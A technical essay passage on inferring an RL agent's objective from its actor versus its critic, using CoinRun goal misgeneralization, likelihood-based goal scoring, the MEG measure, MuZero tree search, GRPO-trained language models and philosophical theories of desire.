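A prediction is more useful if an observer can make it without running the network, such as "it will go for the coin". It has to be short and apply to levels that nobody has tried yet. The relevant comparison is therefore between two compact objectives, one inferred from the actor's behaviour and one read from the critic's outputs. An observer can use each to predict what the agent will do in a new level, then score it by the probability it gave to what the agent did.

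An objective alone implies only what a perfect agent would do, so a single mistake would refute it. Any scoring method therefore needs a model of how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Scoring goals against reflexes

Langosco and colleagues took their criterion for goal misgeneralization from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which formalizes an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that we can describe the same system either mechanically or as pursuing goals, and that the better description is the more useful one.

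To score a goal, the method first works out which moves are best for that goal in every position. It assumes that the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. Since nobody knows $\epsilon$, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step, a path of $T$ steps with $k$ best moves has the probability

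$$p(\tau \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k}.$$

Given the goal, a ten-step path without mistakes has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Random movement would produce it about once in a million attempts. If five of the ten moves are mistakes, the path's probability given the goal is 1.5 in a million, so the goal predicts the path barely better than random movement does.

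Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths through a small grid world with four balloons as possible goals. In the rival description, the mover is a device, which in this test reacts only to the type of square in front of it and its previous move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | As a device | As an agent with a goal |
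|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The goal description scored better than the device description even for the agent that took a long detour, because its balloon was hard to reach by accident. In the fourth case, the goal description scored better only because the method allowed the agent to change goals on the way. With a single fixed goal, its score was 92.1, and the device description would have scored better. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer considers.

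When Langosco and colleagues applied the method to their own grid world, a path to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as goal-seeking and 30 as a device. A path to the goal's actual location scored 10.5 and 30.5. The comparison shows that both paths look goal-directed, but it does not show which goal the agent has. For that, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the individual goals:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

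Here $\eta(R)$ is the probability the observer gave goal $R$ before seeing the path, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability of the path $\tau$ if the agent was pursuing $R$. In the grid world, every accessible square was a possible goal, and all were equally likely at the start. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful starting list of goals is generally hard to define. In CoinRun, it would have to include coins, walls, the right-hand end and anything else the network might have learned to respond to.

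Orseau and colleagues also scored a path that turned each time it met a wall. A simple reflex predicted the path better than a goal of avoiding walls. "Move right" in CoinRun may be the same kind of reflex. One reason to call it a goal is that the agent gets to the right-hand end past many different arrangements of enemies and obstacles, and a description in terms of reflexes would need a response for each of them. Nobody has done the calculation for CoinRun, so it is not known which description would predict the agent better.

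### Scoring a known objective

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from one given objective and measure how well the pursuit of it predicts an agent's behaviour. This suits a critic, whose outputs can supply the objective. They model the agent's choices with a softmax rule:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

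The number $\beta$ sets how closely the choices follow the objective. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at a large positive $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action. In tasks with several steps, $Q$ assumes that the agent's later choices are equally noisy. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the improvement over random guessing at the best-fitting $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right],$$

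where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting rule also predicts 80%, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Multiplying the objective by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. This is convenient for critics, because training often rescales the rewards and the units of the critic's output mean little. But multiplying by a negative constant also leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, which is negative for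 an agent that does worse on the objective than random choice would.

In CoinRun, the objective "move right" has to refer to the player's position in the level. If it referred to the buttons the agent presses, it would only restate the behaviour, because any policy without randomness scores the maximum for some objective defined over its own actions.

They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an end only through some means, the agent looks at least as directed towards the means as towards the end. In the training levels, the player could get the coin only by reaching the place where the coin always was. Even a perfect coin-seeker would therefore have looked at least as directed towards that place as towards the coin, and no amount of data from those levels could have told the two objectives apart.

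In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made a small grid-world task easier by enlarging the goal region. Optimal agents then scored lower for pursuing the true objective, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. Collecting moved coins in CoinRun is similarly weak evidence that an agent is pursuing them, since a program that chose randomly among three rightward or downward moves collected more than half.

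MEG measures prediction only in the situations the agent encounters, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when the situations change, but leave the idea to future work.

### A worked comparison at the permeable wall

The wall that the CoinRun player could pass through is a simple place to compare the two objectives, because it offers essentially two options. A critic that estimates $V$ does not score actions directly, so the observer has to know where each action leads. Take the invented values from before, 9 just in front of the wall and 5 just beyond it, and ignore the tiny effect of discounting over one step. With $\beta = 1$, the critic's objective gives the probability of crossing as

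$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^9} \approx 0.018.$$

The agent crossed all 114 times it reached the wall. If we treat the crossings as independent, their log-likelihood under the critic's objective is $114 \ln 0.018 \approx -458$. A "move right" objective that predicts crossing 98% of the time scores $114 \ln 0.98 \approx -2.3$. Scores closer to zero indicate a better fit. The table includes two other rules for comparison.

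| Rule | Predicted chance of crossing | Log-likelihood of 114 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's objective, $\beta = 1$ | 1.8% | −458 |
| Critic's objective, best $\beta$ that is not negative | 50% | −79 |
| Extrapolation from earlier crossings | 50%, rising to 99% | −4.7 |
| "Move right" | 98% | −2.3 |

The figure of −458 depends on an arbitrary choice of $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ raises the score of the critic's objective until, at $\beta = 0$, it predicts as well as a coin toss. A negative $\beta$ would raise the score further. The unsigned version of MEG would give the agent a perfect 0.69 per crossing with respect to the critic's objective, because the agent always does the opposite of what would maximize that objective. But on the way to the wall, the agent moves towards higher value estimates, which requires a positive $\beta$, so no single value of $\beta$ fits both parts of the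 level well.

The third rule involves no goal. It gives the first crossing a 50% chance and raises that estimate after each crossing, so its predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 114/115. Their product is 1/115, which has a logarithm of −4.7, so this rule does nearly as well as "move right". The crossings are therefore strong evidence against the critic's objective, but they hardly distinguish a goal of moving right from a habit of walking through this kind of wall. Another hundred crossings would not change that. Showing that the goal is useful would require using it to predict what the agent does in a different kind of situation.

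The comparison also unfairly favours the actor's objective. "Move right" was the natural hypothesis only because the agent had already run past moved coins to the right-hand end, and 98% would not have been a reasonable figure if the agent had often stopped at the wall. The critic's objective came only from the critic's outputs, not from what the actor did. In a fair test, researchers would write down both objectives and both error rates before trying a new kind of level.

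Treating the crossings as independent also exaggerates the evidence. They all involve the same kind of wall and perhaps a single trained network, and a network that crosses once will probably cross every time. If one agent made all 114 crossings, they may be little better evidence about agents in general than a single crossing.

The critic's objective sometimes predicts what the agent will do. The Crafter agent's critic usually favoured the step into the lava, although lava was familiar from that agent's training.

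### Agents whose values choose the action

In Q-learning, the value function rather than a separate policy predicts the agent's actions by construction, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimated $Q$ except during occasional random exploration.

A summary of those values can still be a poor guide to individual actions, because a tiny change in the estimates can reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changed the highest-valued action in a state during training on 15 Atari games. The action changed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for a second, very different agent. The paper also reports an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, whose median estimate was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the action in 10% of states.

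The changes continued late in training, at about 5% of states per update, even after the agent's score had stopped improving. An algorithm that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced the changes, which fits the explanation that small gaps are partly responsible. The changes were about as frequent when the agent learned from the rewards it had actually received, so bootstrapping was not the cause. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes similar unintended changes in agents with separate policy networks, where value changes and policy changes reinforce each other.

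The churn stops when training stops, and the same observation then always produces the same values. But the late-training results show that a coarse prediction can stay accurate for longer than a detailed one. In Pong, the agent's preferred action kept changing in some states while it was arguably playing optimally. The prediction that it would win remained good throughout, although a list of its moves would soon have been out of date.

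### Tree search combines both parts

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses its policy and its value function together each time it acts. It also has a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. Before each move, it runs a number of simulations through a tree of possible futures. At each point in the tree it picks the action that maximises

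$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for the action, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those tries, based on predicted rewards and the value function's estimate at the end of each simulation. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. An action to which the policy gives a high probability gets an early advantage, which shrinks each time the search tries that action. When the search ends, the agent chooses among the available actions according to how often the search tried each one.

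Whether the policy or the value function determines the agent's action depends on how many simulations the search runs. Suppose a MuZero-like agent stands at the permeable wall. Its policy gives crossing 98% and staying 2%, but its search always finds a value of 0 for crossing and 1 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Untried actions count as 0. If the first simulation follows the policy, the search tries only crossing for about the first 48 simulations. Then it tries staying, finds the higher value, and gives staying nearly all the remaining simulations.

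With 50 simulations, the number MuZero used for Atari, at least 48 would go to crossing, and the agent would almost certainly cross. With 800, the number it used for board games, about 750 would go to staying, and the agent would usually stay. The networks are the same in both cases, so an observer who knew only the policy's objective or only the critic's would correctly predict only one of the two results.

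The two parts often agree by the end of training, since MuZero trains its policy to match the results of its own searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with one simulation per move, when the policy alone determines the action. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined how far the search can be trusted when it departs from familiar behaviour, using agents trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Searching gave substantially better results than the policy alone, but the learned model became less accurate as the behaviour it evaluated moved further from the behaviour that produced its training data. The policy reduced the effect of these errors by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate. In an unfamiliar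 situation, the values may therefore be least reliable for the actions that would overturn the policy's choice.

For the robots whose value network chose among actions proposed by the policy, an observer would need the policy to identify the candidate actions and the value network to predict which one the robot would take.

### Language models trained without a critic

Many recent language models have no critic that researchers could examine for an objective, because their developers train them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which replaces the critic's estimate. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then gets an advantage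 of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before the algorithm rescales them.

*EVPO* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant approach for tasks where a program can check the answer, and *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models and agents train without a value network. One reason to drop the value network, or critic, is memory. PPO's critic for a language model is usually a second network as large as the policy, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that removing it frees close to half the memory of a training run. Another reason is that, according to *EVPO*, a critic often adds more noise to the advantages than it removes, because rewards are rare and the number of possible texts is enormous.

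Some researchers are trying to bring critics back, especially for long tasks where an agent takes many steps before learning whether it succeeded. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. *EVPO* switches between a critic and the group average, depending on how well the critic is currently predicting.

An observer can infer an objective from the behaviour of a model trained with GRPO, but the model has no value output to compare it with. During training, the group average estimates how well the current policy does on a question, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. The finished model does not output that quantity. Its internal features may still contain information about value, as the features of Garcin and colleagues' separate actors did,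 but finding such information would not show that the model uses it to choose its words.

*Unlocking the Critic* takes an actor and a critic from a PPO run on mathematics, freezes the critic, and continues to train the actor with the critic's calibrated estimate as the only reward. An objective inferred from that critic might predict the actor's current answers poorly but still predict the direction in which they will change during this training.

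### If desires are dispositions to act

Even if "move right" kept predicting the agent's behavior best in fair tests, whether the agent wants to move right would still depend on what a desire is.

Some theories treat a desire as a disposition to act. To want the coin is to be disposed to do whatever you expect to get you the coin. In Dennett's version, we are justified in attributing a desire to a system when doing so helps predict what the system will do. If that is right, the likelihood scores are direct evidence about what an agent wants, and at the permeable wall they favour the actor's objective. The agent can have wants in this sense without a critic or a search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently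 arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

Critics of this view object that it attributes desires to too many things. A falling stone is disposed to reach the ground, but nobody thinks it wants to. The best reply is that we should attribute a goal only when it predicts behavior better than a description without goals. Physics gives the stone's exact path, while a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the path curves. The CoinRun agent only partly meets this standard. At the wall, extrapolating from earlier crossings predicted its behavior nearly as well as a goal did, so the case for a goal rests mostly on how the agent deals with obstacles.

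A second difficulty is that behaviour can fail to express a desire. A CoinRun agent that had learned to seek the wall might keep running once the wall was out of sight, as if it wanted to go right. A defender of the dispositional view can reply that dispositions include what the agent would do in other circumstances, such as if the wall stayed in sight. That reply is a reason to test the actor in more varied circumstances, but not to consult the critic instead.

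### If desires depend on reward

Timothy Schroeder argues instead, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), that reward is the essence of desire, and that motivation and pleasure are its typical effects. To desire something, on his view, is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, and a reward is whatever drives a certain kind of learning.

Schroeder's theory is about creatures with brains, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to PPO. The game gives reward only for the coin, but the CoinRun critic did not respond to the coin, so it is hard to argue that the agent represents the coin as a reward. The wall is a better candidate because the critic's output was highest there. During training, reaching the wall would therefore reinforce the preceding moves even if no coin followed.

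On this reading, even if the actor's objective better predicts what the agent does now, the critic may still matter because it affects what the agent learns next. If training resumed at the permeable wall, the critic's estimates would at first discourage crossing. The critic's objective therefore predicts how the agent's behaviour would begin to change, at least until the critic corrected its estimates.

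The reward view is hardest to defend for an agent that has finished training. If the agent's desires were in its critic, deleting the value output would remove them without changing its behaviour. A defender could accept this and argue that agents with identical behaviour can have different desires, since people sometimes keep up a habit after they stop wanting what it brings. The view is easier to defend for agents that keep learning after deployment, because deleting the critic would change how they later behave.

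One could also see the critic's output as a belief. When an expected reward fails to arrive, training lowers the estimate, just as a person gives up a belief that turns out to be false. A desire for a coin, by contrast, does not become false when there is no coin. But the critic's estimates also reshape the policy, which is closer to what a desire does, so the output may not be clearly a belief or a desire.

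### Habits that contradict the critic

A critic can respond strongly to something the agent does not want. For example, someone who has never taken heroin may have a reward system that would respond to it very strongly, yet it would be wrong to say that this person wants heroin. They have learned to avoid it, and the same reward system produced that habit by responding to other things earlier in their life. The habit now generalises in a way that conflicts with how that system would respond to the drug. On this argument, the person's values are stored in the actor, as a result of their history, and someone who could examine only the critic could not work them out.

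The argument fits how critics train actors. Early in training, a critic's estimates reinforce steps that lead to better experience, and the actor may keep these habits after the estimates have changed. The steps can contribute to training without being goals of the trained agent.

The strongest reply is that the person's critic does steer them away from heroin, because when they consider taking it they imagine addiction and its consequences, and the critic gives those outcomes a low value. If so, the critic determines deliberate choices as well as learning, and the actor departs from it only through errors of generalisation. Such errors are most likely in unfamiliar environments, so this is a large exception there. The player that runs through the wall may be making such an error.

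The reply also requires an agent that predicts the outcomes of its options and evaluates them before it acts. MuZero does this in every search. A plain PPO agent does not, so its critic cannot change a decision even when it disagrees with the policy. In the earlier tree search example, the agent with 50 simulations followed its policy through the wall, while the one with 800 searched long enough to find that its value function favoured staying.
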